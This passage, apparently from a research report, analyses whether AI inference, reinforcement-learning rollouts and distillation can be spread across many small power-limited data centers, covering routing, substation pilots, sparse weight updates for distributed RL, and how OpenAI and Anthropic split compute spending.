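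Google has divided inference among clusters in the US and Europe, and the routing added less than 1% overhead, according to Lorica. A Google Cloud engineer also ran inference on TPUs in two regions to test what happens when one fails. These tests show that inference can be divided among a few large sites. Forty or a thousand small sites would be harder for the software to manage.

The current product has limits that would matter at that scale. Google Cloud's *Set up the multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway* describes one configuration in which a pool of model servers can span at most two clusters, because each cluster uses 24 of the 50 network groups allowed. According to Google Cloud, the gateway measures response times only for successful requests, so it may underestimate the load on a site that is returning errors and send it even more traffic. A longer time limit for requests reduces the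 problem. *Distributed inference turns stranded power into AI compute* (Anthony, 2026) reports that, according to an executive at the computer maker Dell, customers want one control system for as many as 1,000 small sites with spare power. Although this is a seller's account, it suggests that customers don't yet have such a system.

Operators can use the same software when the local grid is short of power. They stop sending new requests to the site, let the current ones finish and turn down the chips. Most answers take seconds or minutes, so the site can cut its power use quickly. A training run can pause for an hour, but people are waiting for answers from inference, so operators have to move that work to another site or drop the less urgent requests.

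Moving the work requires idle chips somewhere else. If one of forty equal sites shuts down, each of the others has to take on 2.6% more work. If ten shut down in the same heat wave, each remaining site has to take on a third more. A company can avoid needing most of these idle chips by spreading its sites over several regions and giving some requests lower priority. Google's gateway lets operators set such priorities, so that urgent requests go first and the rest wait.

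In the DCFlex project, EPRI and its partners plan to test this kind of shift between data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago when the Virginia grid is congested (EPRI, 2026). The two places are far enough apart that their busiest hours should often differ.

### The pilot beside substations

EPRI's pilot of 5–20 MW sites beside substations will test whether a group of very small sites can work as one. EPRI announced the project, which has three corporate partners, in February 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the warehouse owner Prologis looks for land and buildings and handles permits, InfraPartners builds the data centers in a factory, and NVIDIA supplies the computing equipment. Local utilities check how much power each substation can spare, while EPRI chooses locations and measures how well the sites perform.

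Sooter expects to find 3 to 5 MW of spare capacity at a typical underused substation, and perhaps 10 MW at some. That is too little for most data center operators. His solution is to find five such substations in one city and sell them as a single 25 MW project.

The size of the pilot is unclear. EPRI's goal for 2026 was at least five pilot sites, while AI Nexus Daily gives a figure of about 25 sites across five utilities. The figures would agree if each "pilot site" were a group of five data centers served by one utility, but neither source says so. Twenty-five sites would total between 125 and 500 MW, about as much as one or two ordinary large data centers.

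NVIDIA and EPRI estimate that work will have to move to a different substation only about 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Sooter also says that moving work away from busy substations could double the total power available. These two claims may assume different site designs. A site that uses only the power its substation can spare at peak hardly ever has to move work, while a site that uses twice as much has to move some at every local peak. According to the article, peak loads on the grid can last up to 200 hours a year, or about 2% of the time.

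The group-of-five design can cover for a broken transformer at one substation but not for a city-wide shortage, because five substations in one city reach their peaks on the same hot afternoons. To cover a city-wide shortage, the operator needs spare chips in another region.

Spieler says the spare capacity at the country's 55,000 substations adds up quickly. At 5 MW each, it would total 275 GW. That is more than three times the 76 GW that the grid could supply to new data centers with light curtailment, so power plants and transmission lines would reach their limits long before the substations did. But a company that needs a few gigawatts for inference would use only a small part of either amount.

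Neither EPRI's announcement nor the May article reports that any site has opened. The plan was to start building by the end of 2026, and in December of that year Lorica still described replacing a large campus with forty small sites as a proposal. The pilot is therefore evidence that serious companies expect the idea to work, but it can't yet show how quickly a utility connects a 5 MW site or what one costs to run.

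A separate project in Virginia is at an even earlier stage. Prime Storage, a self-storage company, wants to convert part of a building in James City County into a 5 MW inference site. This first site still needs rezoning and a permit. WVTF reports that Prime Storage's parent company has hundreds of candidate sites for a network planned with Microsoft and the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha. The parent company's properties may already have usable power, but each conversion needs local permission.

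### Voice, and agents that make many calls

Voice assistants have the least time to respond. People in conversation usually reply within about 200 milliseconds, and a voice service has roughly that long to understand the speech, run the model and produce a sound. The round trip to a site 1,000 km away takes 10 of those milliseconds, and the round trip to one 6,000 km away takes 60. A company would therefore want to serve voice users from their own continent, but it could still divide the work among dozens of sites there.

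An agent incurs the travel delay every time it calls the model. If it calls a model across the Atlantic 200 times in a task, the calls spend a total of 12 seconds in the fibre. If the model writes 200 tokens per call, at 50 per second, the writing takes more than 13 minutes and the delay adds 1.5% to that time. If each call produces only 20 tokens, the delay adds 15%, which a user might notice. The company can remove most of the delay by running the agent's tools, such as its file storage and test programs, in the same data center as the model. These agents run a little slower when served from far away, but they don't require a large site.

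### Cached context

A long conversation is tied to one site, at least for a while, because its KV cache is large. The cache for Llama 3.1 405B takes about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation with 100,000 tokens of context has a cache of about 52 gigabytes, while the text itself is only 0.4 megabytes.

If the next request in that session goes to another site, the company can either send the cache, which takes about 40 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, or send the text and have the new site reread it. Rereading takes roughly 10^17 operations, which is a little over a minute of one GPU's time at 30% of its peak, or about a second if the 72 GPUs in a rack share the work. Rereading is usually the better choice. Newer models often have much smaller caches, which makes either option faster.

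A session can therefore move between sites occasionally, but moving it constantly would waste GPU time. An agent that made 100 calls with this much context, each to a site without the cache, would use almost two hours of GPU time re-reading its history. The router avoids this by sending each session back to the site and server that hold its cache. Google Cloud quotes an engineer at the social media company Snap as saying that, with this kind of routing, up to 75–80% of the text is already in the cache.

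Sending requests to servers that already have the relevant text cached can conflict with balancing the load. Google Cloud warns that routing strictly by cache can be dangerous. If thousands of users ask about the same long document, for example, the server that has it cached gets more requests than it can handle while others are idle. A good router sometimes avoids a queue by sending a request to a less busy server, even though that server must process the document again.

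Moving all of a site's conversations also takes little computing. If a 25 MW site running a model like Llama 3.1 had to leave the grid with 180,000 conversations in progress, averaging 5,000 tokens each, a second site of the same size could reprocess them all in about a minute. Cached context adds a little computing and complicates routing, but it doesn't prevent inference from being divided among sites.

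### Small pools and idle chips

Demand varies from moment to moment, so every site needs some spare capacity, but larger sites need proportionally less. If requests arrive independently, the standard deviation of the number in progress is about the square root of its average. The table below shows the spare capacity needed to cover three standard deviations, again assuming 20 users per GPU.

| Pool | Average requests in progress | Spare capacity needed |
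| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW campus | 7.2 million | 0.1% |
| 25 MW site | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 5 MW site | 36,000 | 1.6% |
| One rack | 1,440 | 8% |

For a popular model, forty separate 25 MW sites would waste less than 1% more of their chips than one campus. The loss is larger for models that few people use. A model with 20 users at a time still takes up its full share of a rack's memory, so the company would keep it at one or two sites and send all its users there.

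Requests from the same region aren't independent, because people there are awake at the same time. A site that served only its own city would be half idle at night. Sooter first expected inference's power use to follow people's waking hours, but changed his mind when he saw agents working through the night. Routing also helps, because European requests can go to American sites while most Americans are asleep. Rye and Guedez say their gateway solves the problem of chips sitting idle in one cluster while another cluster can't use them.

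### Data-location rules

Some laws and many contracts restrict which countries a customer's data can enter. For example, a hospital or bank may require that its requests stay within its own country. A router can easily follow such a rule by excluding the forbidden sites, but the company then can't use spare capacity abroad for those customers. Its fleet-wide power limit splits into several smaller ones. If all its German customers insisted on German sites, the power it could get in Germany would limit how many of them it could serve, however much power it had in Texas.

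Where rules require inference to run in the user's country, a company serving twenty countries needs at least twenty sites, so the rules don't concentrate inference at giant campuses. Their drawback is that inference can be short of power in one country and not in another.

### More copies of the weights to protect

Dividing inference among sites makes the model's weights harder to protect. A 1 GW campus may hold thousands of copies in its chips' memory, but one security perimeter protects them all, while each of forty smaller sites needs its own. A trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a thief who gets into the least secure site can take the whole model.

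Small sites are expensive to guard and staff for the amount of computing they hold. If each site needs twenty guards and technicians at $150,000 a year each, they cost $12 million over the four years that the racks might last. That is 3% of the price of the racks at a 25 MW site and 16% at a 5 MW site. Remote monitoring would reduce the cost, and encrypting the weights everywhere except inside the chips would make a break-in less useful to a thief.

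For most models, this is one more cost that favours sites of 20 MW or more over sites of 5 MW. It could become a firm limit for models that a developer considers dangerous in the wrong hands. A company might reasonably run such a model only at a few heavily guarded campuses, and not in a converted storage building. It would then be choosing to limit its inference to the power available at those campuses, even though the computing could run anywhere.

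## Which parts of reinforcement learning can be spread out

Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but most of its computing goes into rollouts, which are inference. A company can therefore keep the trainer at one site and run the rest wherever it has power, as long as new weights reach the other sites soon enough.

### What crosses each link

In each round of RL, GPUs called rollout workers run the current model on a set of problems. The model acts in programs called environments, which carry out its commands and score the results. The trainer computes gradients from the scored attempts, updates the weights and sends them to the workers for the next round.

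Scores often matter only relative to one another. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the workers make several attempts at each problem, and the trainer compares each score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts for +0.75 and a failure for −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the group provides no training signal, and many systems discard it and generate more attempts.

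*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that spread this loop across the internet. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, kept the trainer on its own cluster and generated the rollouts on GPUs contributed by volunteers around the world. The model had 32 billion weights. In each round, it made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the trainer updated the weights eight times. The table uses an assumed average of 6,000 tokens per attempt, the middle of the range of lengths the model was asked for in the main run.

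| Link | What it carries | Amount per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers to trainer | Text of 4,096 attempts, with scores | About 100 MB |
| Trainer to workers | New weights at 2 bytes each | 62 GB to each worker |
| Between the trainer's own chips | Gradients at 4 bytes per weight | 128 GB, eight times |

The weights take up about 600 times as much data as the attempts, and every worker needs its own copy.

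The attempts take up more space with a mixture-of-experts model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights. Small numerical differences can make the trainer choose different experts for a token than the rollout worker did, which adds noise to the gradient. The workers therefore record the experts they chose and send that record with the text. If a model picks 8 experts in each of 60 layers and each choice takes 2 bytes, the record is about a kilobyte per token, roughly 250 times the size of the text. The attempts in the table would then come to 24 GB. That is still manageable because the workers send the attempts gradually, as each one finishes.

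### How old the workers' weights can be

Policy staleness is the number of updates the trainer has made since it produced the version of the model that a worker is using. (In RL, the model is also called the policy.) A company could avoid staleness by having the workers wait for new weights before each round, but then expensive GPUs would sit idle. Most large systems let the workers continue with the old weights while the trainer computes the next ones.

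The drawback is that the trainer learns from an older model's attempts, which the current model might not make. Algorithms like GRPO use the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities for each token, and limit that ratio so that a few unusual tokens can't dominate the update. This works less well as the two models become more different.

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose along the same curve as with no delay. The main run used a delay of two steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a recommendation to keep the delay within eight steps.

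A test on a model with 1.5 billion weights is weak evidence about one with a trillion. Jaghouar and colleagues found that their 32-billion-weight models became unstable during training in ways that the smaller ones didn't, and they had to clip the gradients aggressively to delay a collapse. They don't attribute this to staleness, but a large model that is already hard to keep stable may tolerate less of it.

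Engineers can limit the problem in two ways. Workers can switch to new weights mid-attempt, so that the later tokens come from a newer model. Cursor did this for Composer 2, and Prime Intellect did it in a later run (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The INTELLECT-3 system also discards any attempt that spans too many versions of the model.

Longer tasks will make staleness worse wherever the workers are. If the trainer finishes a round every 22 minutes, as it did in one of the INTELLECT-2 runs, an agent that spends three hours on a task will finish it with weights that are eight rounds old. A network delay of a few minutes adds little to that.

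### Fourteen minutes to send the weights

In INTELLECT-2, sending the 62 GB of weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The trainer was idle only briefly because it worked on earlier attempts during the transfer. But the delay meant the workers had to be two steps behind the trainer instead of one.

Sending a model with a trillion weights over the same links would take seven and a half hours, in which time the trainer could finish 20 more rounds. If RL systems had to send all the weights each time, a frontier developer would need either very fast links or a single site for the trainer and all the workers.

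About 99% of the weights that the workers use are exactly the same after a typical update, so the workers don't need a full new copy each time. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this to rounding. The trainer keeps its master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, but the chips that run the model round each weight to a coarser 16-bit format called BF16. BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values between 0.0625 and 0.125 are about 0.0005 apart.

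RL updates are much smaller than the gaps between adjacent BF16 values. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. A weight near 0.1 would need around 160 moves of that size in the same direction to reach the next BF16 value, so only about one in 160 of these weights changes its rounded value in any one step.

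| Size of the weight | Gap between BF16 values | Share that change in one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.04% |

Most weights in a language model are between 0.01 and 1 in size, which is consistent with an average of around 1%.

The small updates accumulate in the trainer's master copy until they push a weight past a rounding boundary, and then the trainer sends the new value. The workers always have exactly the same weights as if the trainer had sent everything.

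Sending only the weights that change depends on the low learning rates of RL. At a rate a hundred times higher, about 60% of the weights near 0.1 would change at every step. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers have a separate reason to keep the rate low enough that few weights change. The method wouldn't help with ordinary pretraining, where the chips exchange gradients, because about 99% of the numbers in a gradient are not zero.

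### A trillion weights over a 100-gigabit link

A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2,000 GB, or 16,000 gigabits, so sending them all over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If only 1% have changed, the new values take up 20 GB and can be sent in 1.6 seconds.

The workers also have to know which weights to replace. Storing each changed weight's position takes 4 bytes, twice as much as its value, so the total is 60 GB and the saving is a factor of 33 instead of 100. In general, if a share ρ of the weights changes, the sparse update is smaller than the full one by a factor of

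X = 2 ÷ (ρ × (2 + 4)) = 1 ÷ (3ρ)

If more than a third of the weights changed, it would be cheaper to send them all.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) encodes the positions of changed weights in fewer bytes by sending the gap from each one to the next. When 1% of weights change, the average gap is 100, and in most of the model the gaps fit in 2 bytes. Ordinary lossless compression also shrinks the values to 60–70% of their size, so each changed weight takes 3.2 bytes at best.

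| What the trainer sends | Size | At 100 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | At 590 Mbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights | 2,000 GB | 160 s | 27 min | 7.5 hours |
| Changed values and 4-byte positions | 60 GB | 4.8 s | 48 s | 14 min |
| The same, compressed | 32 GB | 2.6 s | 26 s | 7 min |

These times are for one destination. A trainer sending 60 GB separately to each of forty sites over one 100-gigabit link would need more than three minutes. INTELLECT-2 avoided this kind of bottleneck by using relay servers to pass the weights on to the workers, and a company could use shared cloud storage in the same way.

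### Three systems that send only the changes

Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSE, ran over the public internet with models of 7 billion weights and workers in several parts of the world. The average update was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB model. Checks confirmed that the workers reconstructed the weights exactly after every update. More than 98.5% of the weights were unchanged even when the workers' copies were up to 32 steps old. The researchers calculate that if the trainer and workers compute for 50 seconds between transfers, keeping them busy 90% of the time takes about 20 gigabits per second when sending all the weights and 0.2 gigabits per second with PULSE.

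SparseRL-Sync works with much larger models. Hu and colleagues measured models of 8 to 671 billion weights and found that at least 98% of the weights stayed the same at every step. Updates were 32 to 54 times smaller than the full model before compression and 60 to 101 times smaller after it. On 128 GPUs without the cluster's fast network, an uncompressed update to a 106-billion-weight model took 2.3 seconds instead of 45.6, a 20-fold speed-up that is less than the reduction in data. They project that an update to the 671-billion-weight model would take about 10 seconds instead of nearly five minutes. They also trained a 30-billion-weight model for 500 steps with each method, and the average rewards were the same to four decimal places.

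The savings depend on the number format. In the 30-billion-weight model, 0.6% of weights changed at each step in BF16, compared with 2.4% in FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but has smaller gaps between values, and less than 0.1% in the 8-bit format FP8. The updates will shrink further as developers move to lower precision to save computation.

*AuroraRL* (2026) also has a trainer in the US and workers on several continents. Its developers expect it to save even more with very large mixture-of-experts models, reasoning that only the experts in use change at each step. Hu and colleagues' measurements don't support that reasoning. In their 30-billion-weight model, 98% of the experts' weight matrices changed at least slightly in every one of ten updates. The savings come from individual weights that stay the same, so a system can't get them by skipping whole experts.

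Smaller updates don't remove all the delay. The trainer still has to find the changed weights, usually by comparing the model with a stored second copy, and convert them from its own layout to the one the workers use. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) reduces this work by running the optimizer's last step backwards to recover the old weights, one piece of the model at a time. On links of 0.1 to 10 gigabits per second, the system was up to 3.2 times as fast as PULSE and up to 19.9 times as fast as ByteCheckpoint, which sends the full model. In tests within one cluster, it also cut the peak use of ordinary memory by at least 87%.

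Peng and colleagues' updates for a 30-billion-weight model took up 2.5 to 2.9 GB, about 16 times less than a full checkpoint. Hu and colleagues' formula gives around 0.6 GB for a model of the same size, because fewer of its weights changed. Savings should therefore range from 15 to 100 times, depending on how a company trains its model. Even a 15-fold saving would be enough for most links between data centers.

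### Runs across several sites

Composer 2 is the published example closest to RL at a frontier developer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on code before the RL stage. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Composer 2 is a specialised model, but the run shows that a company can do RL on a model with a trillion weights without putting everything on one campus.

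The production run used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. After every step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage. Inference clusters in the US and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Each update was a few gigabytes. Cursor says the uploads never delayed the trainer, and that training continued through many partial or full outages of the inference and environment services.

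Fireworks, which ran the inference, gives more detail in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*. In its sample setup, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and the average update is 20.3 GiB. The system also sends a full copy from time to time, so over 50 steps it saves 94% of the traffic, rather than the 98% it would save by sending only updates. That is consistent with two full copies in 50 steps, which would make up about two thirds of the remaining traffic.

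Fireworks says a new version takes a few minutes to reach every cluster. A 100-gigabit link could carry 20.3 GiB in less than two seconds, so most of that time must go to other work, such as compression and storage, or to slower links. Fireworks sells this service, so it benefits from the claim that companies don't need giant clusters for RL. But it also says the trainer needs tightly connected hardware and that its system doesn't get rid of staleness.

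*ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system with a central trainer and workers connected over wide-area networks. The system matched the quality of centralized RL on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, at a lower cost.

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, even though it had already shown that it could spread the workers around the world. It trained the 106-billion-weight model on 512 GPUs joined by a fast network. A cluster of that size needs only about a megawatt, so the company had no power limit to avoid. This suggests that a single site is still more convenient when it is large enough.

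None of these runs comes from one of the largest laboratories. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, considered decentralized RL's prospects highly uncertain because researchers understood RL less well than pretraining. The method has since worked with a trillion weights in Composer 2, which removes part of that doubt. It is still unknown whether it works as well with ten times as many GPUs.

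### How much of the computing can leave the campus

In INTELLECT-2, the workers used 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer, or 82% of the total. A Fireworks product page, *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale*, puts inference at about 80% of RL. The two figures are close, but one comes from a run with an unusual design and the other from a company that sells inference.

Going by operation counts, training would seem to need more compute than generation. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the model. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, about three times as many operations. If the trainer used each token once, it would do three quarters of the total operations.

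The workers need more GPUs because they run at a small fraction of their peak speed when generating text. A GPU that generates 1,000 tokens per second with a model like DeepSeek-V3 performs about 1.5% of the operations it could, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. It takes a millisecond per token, while a trainer GPU running at 30% of its peak takes about 0.15 milliseconds. The workers would therefore account for about 87% of the GPU time, and power use depends more on GPU time than on the number of operations.

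The workers' share falls when the model reads much more than it writes. Suppose a coding agent writes one token for every four tokens of files and test results that it reads. The workers can read those four tokens in about 0.2 milliseconds, but the trainer has to process all five, so the workers' share would fall to about 60%. Discarded attempts raise the share because they use the workers' time but not the trainer's. INTELLECT-2 kept generating until it had a full batch of useful attempts, which Jaghouar and colleagues considered an advantage because it gave the volunteers more to do.

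If the trainer has to stay at one site, the most power an RL run can use is the site's power limit divided by the trainer's share of the run's power.

| Workers' share | Largest run, as a multiple of the site limit | With a 25 MW site | With a 946 MW site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 50 MW | 1.9 GW |
| 60% | 2.5 | 63 MW | 2.4 GW |
| 82% | 5.5 | 138 MW | 5.2 GW |
| 90% | 10 | 250 MW | 9.5 GW |

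The last column uses the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026. A company with a site that size could power a very large RL run if it had enough capacity elsewhere for the workers. Forty, the imaginary company with forty sites of 25 MW, could use up to 138 MW for one RL run at the INTELLECT-2 ratio, compared with 25 MW for a pretraining run at one site. Most of its 1,000 MW would still be left out of the run.

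Rollouts also suit unreliable power better than customer inference, because no customer is waiting for the answer. If a site has to leave the grid for an hour, its workers can stop and the trainer can use attempts from other sites. Composer 2's system saves snapshots of unfinished attempts so it can resume them later. Companies can also run rollouts on their inference GPUs when customers don't need the capacity. Fireworks says Cursor used some of the same capacity for RL and for its product.

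However, each rollout site needs a full copy of the weights, and during RL the company hasn't released the model yet. The cost of protecting many copies already favours larger sites for inference, and it may matter even more here.

### When the trainer is too big for one site

As in pretraining, each copy of the model has to stay at one site and the copies have to combine their gradients at every update, but the updates come less often. The INTELLECT-2 trainer made eight updates in about 22 minutes, or one every 2.75 minutes, compared with one every 4.8 seconds in Epoch AI's hypothetical pretraining run. If a company split the trainer for a trillion-weight model between two sites and made updates at that pace, exchanging 2,000 GB of gradients in 5% of the time between updates would require a link of about 2 terabits per second, which one pair of fibres can carry. Updating ten times as often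 would require ten times the capacity, which a dedicated cable could still easily carry.

Splitting the trainer across sites joined by slower links is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for several steps, with their method of sending only the changes that matter. Four trainers matched ordinary DiLoCo by the end of training, and with a 7-billion-weight model each sent 1.8 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB. The combined method delays some small updates, and the models sometimes improved more slowly at first. Training was stable with up to eight steps between exchanges for one family of models and four for another. With longer intervals, the rollout workers' weights became too different from each trainer's own. Miahi and Belilovsky tested the combined method only on mathematics problems and models of up to 7 billion weights, so it is much less proven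 than sending updates to remote workers.

### Environments that need many processors

Coding agents need somewhere to run their code. For Composer 2, Cursor gave each attempt its own virtual machine, with a full development environment and a browser. Its system can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster and start more than 500 per second. The INTELLECT-3 run used over 4,000 smaller sandboxes at once for its coding problems.

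These machines run on ordinary processors and use much less power than the GPUs in a large run. If a server draws a kilowatt and holds 50 virtual machines, 200,000 virtual machines need 4,000 servers and about 4 MW. Prime Intellect aims for 256 sandboxes per server, which would cut that to less than 1 MW. Cloud companies have such servers in many places, and Cursor put some of its processors in a region where it had no GPUs for the run.

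Distance matters more between the workers and the sandboxes than elsewhere in the loop, because an agent may run hundreds of commands one after another. Prime Intellect lets its software agents take up to 200 turns, which would add 12 seconds if every command had to cross the Atlantic. Poor software can add a much longer delay. When Prime Intellect first tried to manage thousands of sandboxes with standard tools, each command took up to 2.5 seconds, which would add more than eight minutes over 200 turns. It still makes sense to put the sandboxes near the workers, but both can be far from the trainer.

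Some environments use GPUs to score the attempts. In INTELLECT-3, a second model with 7 billion weights checked mathematics answers that a simpler program had marked wrong. This scoring is also inference, so it can run at any site with a copy of the scoring model.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. If the teacher writes out answers and the student trains on the text, the teacher's part is inference and can run anywhere. The teacher doesn't change, so nobody has to send it new weights and staleness isn't a problem. The teacher can even write its answers months before the student trains on them. Before its RL stage, INTELLECT-3 trained on public collections of answers from DeepSeek-R1, so Prime Intellect didn't need to run that model.

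A student can learn more from each token if it also receives the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, but this means sending much more data. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, each token needs 300 kilobytes instead of 4 bytes. A billion tokens would take up 300 terabytes, which would take almost seven hours to send over a 100-gigabit link. To avoid this delay, engineers can send the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, or put the teacher and student at the same site.

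The student's own training is harder to spread out. If the student is large and learns from trillions of tokens, the work is similar to pretraining. Distillation therefore moves the teacher's computing off the campus but leaves the student's there. How much this eases the site's power limit depends on how much computing the teacher's answers take compared with training the student on them.

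## How AI computing is shared among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

The fourth premise is that a growing share of AI computing can be spread across sites. Testing it requires knowing how the split between pretraining and other computing has changed. Companies disclose little about this split, and the broad categories in their accounts mix work that can be spread out with work that can't.

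### Six uses of the chips

| Use | What the chips do | Where it can run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final pretraining run | Pretrain a model that the company plans to release | One site or a few well-linked ones |
| Research experiments | Train test models of many sizes, including some that never come out | Many sites, except for the largest tests |
| Synthetic data | Run an existing model to write training text | Many sites |
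| Reinforcement learning | Generate rollouts and update the weights | Rollouts at many sites, the trainer at one |
| Internal use | Run models for the company's own staff and agents | Many sites |
| Service to users | Run models for paying and free users | Many sites |

In company accounts, "inference" usually means only the last row. The other rows mostly count as research and development (R&D), although generating synthetic data, rollouts and internal use are also inference computationally. A company that spends most of its computing budget on R&D could therefore still be doing mostly divisible work.

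In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count all the computing that went directly into a released model, including its RL, as part of the "final training run". Their figures are therefore upper bounds for the final pretraining run.

### One company, four different shares

Suppose a company trains on 60,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs and serves its users on 100,000 older H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the GB200 at about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, with server power of 1,833 watts per GPU, compared with 1,275 for the H100. Assume GB200s rent for $3 an hour and H100s for $1.50, and that training reaches 30% of peak speed and inference 10%.

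| Measure | Training | Inference | Training's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 60,000 | 100,000 | 38% |
| Server power | 110 MW | 128 MW | 46% |
| Rent per hour | $180,000 | $150,000 | 55% |
| Operations per second | 9.0e19 | 2.0e19 | 82% |

This company uses most of its chips for inference but performs most of its operations in training. Power is the relevant measure for site and fleet limits, but outside researchers usually have only spending data. Spending is a fair substitute for power when a company uses similar chips for everything. It is a worse guide to operations because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments leave GPUs idle during debugging, after failed jobs and between runs.

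The share of spending that goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference depends on which total it is measured against. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports the Financial Times's figure of $34 billion for OpenAI's total spending in 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. Each use's share of total spending would therefore be about half its share of computing spending.

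### OpenAI's computing shifted towards inference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so inference took about 26% of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. They include $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Inference's share falls to 20% if OpenAI spread the cost over four years, and rises to 31% if the $1 billion was the whole cost.

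For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), again using reported figures, puts OpenAI's split between R&D and inference at roughly even, or about $8 billion each out of $16.3 billion. OpenAI's R&D computing therefore grew by about 60% in a year, while its inference grew more than fourfold. The rise in inference is large even if its share was 31% in 2024, and it is the clearest evidence for the fourth premise.

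These figures probably leave out the inference that Microsoft runs for its own products with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks this could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If it is that large, including it would raise inference to 60% of the 2025 total.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, or 7% of all its computing. Most of that went to GPT-4.5, a very large model released in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million.

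Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on R&D computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their published models. By their estimates, final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. MiniMax's overall share fits the expectation that such companies spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what works instead of testing it. Z.ai's share doesn't, and the estimates have wide error bars.

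That leaves about two thirds of OpenAI's 2024 computing, $4.5 billion, for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. There is no public figure for how much of this was divisible. The divisible share of OpenAI's total computing was 26% if none of the $4.5 billion was divisible and 93% if all of it was. The share was probably closer to 93%, because a 25 MW site can hold thousands of GPUs and many experiments need fewer. But tests just before a large training run may need much of the cluster that will be used for the run. In 2025 the minimum rose to about 50%, because inference alone used that much of OpenAI's computing.

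### Anthropic moved the other way

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The table below uses the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The first two rows are Anthropic's own numbers, the next two are Tom's Hardware's estimates, and the last row combines paying and free users.

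| Computing cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share for all users, at most | 49% | 34% |

The share of Anthropic's computing that served users fell by about 15 percentage points in a year, while OpenAI's share had roughly doubled the year before. Earlier press reports are consistent with a steady decline at Anthropic. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, or 40% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill.

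Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods, and the company says that demand exceeded the computing it had. The 34% therefore partly reflects how Anthropic rationed its chips. Serving customers also became much cheaper relative to revenue. With more power, Anthropic would presumably have served more people.

Divisible work could have kept its share of Anthropic's computing even as the share for users shrank, because R&D includes rollouts, synthetic data and its staff's use of Claude. If a fifth of R&D computing in the first half of 2025 was inference of these kinds, then inference, including service to users, took 59% of the total. To keep that share from falling, inference would have had to grow to 38% of R&D computing a year later. That is plausible if Anthropic greatly expanded RL, but the published breakdown isn't enough to confirm it. Anthropic describes its computing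 as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that computing among them.

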